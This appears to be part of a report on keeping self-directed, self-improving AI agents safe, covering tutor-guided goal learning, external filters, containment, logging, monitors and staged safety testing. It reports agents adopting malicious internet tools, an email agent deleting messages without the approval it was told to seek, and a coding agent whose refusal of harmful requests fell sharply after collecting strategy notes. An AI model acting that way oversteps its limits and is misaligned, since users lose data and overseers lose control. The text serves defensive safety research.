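Something other than the agent should filter the goals it sets for itself. Shao and colleagues tested agents that extend their abilities by adopting software tools from the internet, some of which contained malicious code. Even agents built on leading models of the time failed to recognise and reject the malicious tools nearly 93% of the time. A separate filter could use stricter rules, and training the agent would not weaken it.

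### Human judgement and teachable agents

People can also judge which tasks are worth learning. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on efficiency, such as one in which a person picked promising robots for novelty search. A person could reject dangerous robots in the same way, but the experiment did not test that. People also cannot review thousands of proposals an hour. A model of human preferences could, but Sheth and colleagues warn that it may be misaligned with human values.

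In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) propose agents that set their own goals but also learn from a tutor. They argue that a completely autonomous agent, one that ignored people's needs and expectations, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They base their proposal on guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult steps in now and then.

Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Explore*, built such an agent for a simulated robot arm with five blocks. The agent describes a scene by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether one block is above another. That allows about a billion combinations, of which some 70,000 are physically possible. Training mixes two kinds of episode:

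1. In a social episode, a simulated tutor suggests an arrangement at the edge of what the agent has discovered. If the agent succeeds, the tutor suggests a new one that it can reach by moving one more block. If the agent fails at the new one, it remembers both suggestions and can practise them later.
2. In an autotelic episode, the agent rehearses such suggestions or picks a goal at random from those it has discovered.

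The agent needed only a few suggestions to learn to stack five blocks, which it had not managed alone. Sigaud and colleagues report that a moderate share of social episodes worked better than no social episodes or only social episodes.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn more with a tutor. It is not evidence of safety, because the tutor can add goals but can't forbid any. If the household robot worked like this, its owner could suggest plastic cups, and the robot would still pick wine glasses in its free practice. The simulated tutor also has a complete map of the possible arrangements, and no owner has such a map of a home.

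The agent always pursues the tutor's suggestion at once. Sigaud and colleagues consider this unrealistic and would like future agents to weigh the tutor's goals against their own, which would make some agents more teachable than others, as with children. For safety, though, an agent should not weigh an instruction to stop against its own goals. It could reasonably fold a different towel from the one the tutor suggested, but it should stop handling the glasses when told to.

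### Containment and logging

Practice in a simulator or an isolated computer limits the damage from bad practice goals, but it does not ensure that the resulting policy is safe elsewhere. For example, one of the policies that Liang and colleagues trained in simulation damaged the real robot. As an easy intermediate test, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in one simulator and then running them in a more accurate one, or in the same one with altered physics.

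For agents that act through software, limits should be enforced outside the agent. The inbox agent's instruction to ask first was lost when the software condensed the text containing it. If the email system had required a person to approve each deletion, the agent couldn't have deleted anything without approval, even after losing the instruction.

Logs help people find out what went wrong. A useful log would record each proposed goal, its score, the outcome, and every change to the agent's memory or settings. Saved copies of the agent would also let researchers restart a search several times from the same point with different random seeds, as Ecoffet and colleagues recommend. If the runs soon diverge, one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe. But a log only helps if someone reads it in time to act. Sheth and colleagues propose that inexpensive monitors screen everything and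 pass suspicious cases to more capable ones, though they do not test this.

### Testing after each stage

Repeated testing has the most direct evidence, because Shao and colleagues' tests revealed the decline during Absolute Zero training. Each test should compare the agent with the original model as well as the previous version. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests at first and loses half a percentage point every 10 steps. If it is tested every 10 steps on 200 requests, the difference between consecutive tests has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to detect a half-point loss reliably. After 200 steps, the model has lost 10 points, nearly three times the standard error of the comparison with the original.

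Tests should continue even after training stops changing the model's weights. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent, based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, collect written strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agents on the island also learned through notes, some of which were wrong, so a change to an agent's memory file is as much a reason to retest it as a change to its model.

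Test situations must differ from practice in a way that exposes the flaw being tested for. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a household test in which agents first gain experience on harmless chores and then receive a separate set of harmful instructions. That test would show whether practice had made the agent more willing to obey such instructions, but finding out that the tidying robot protects only transparent objects would take an ordinary request to clear a table with a porcelain vase on it.
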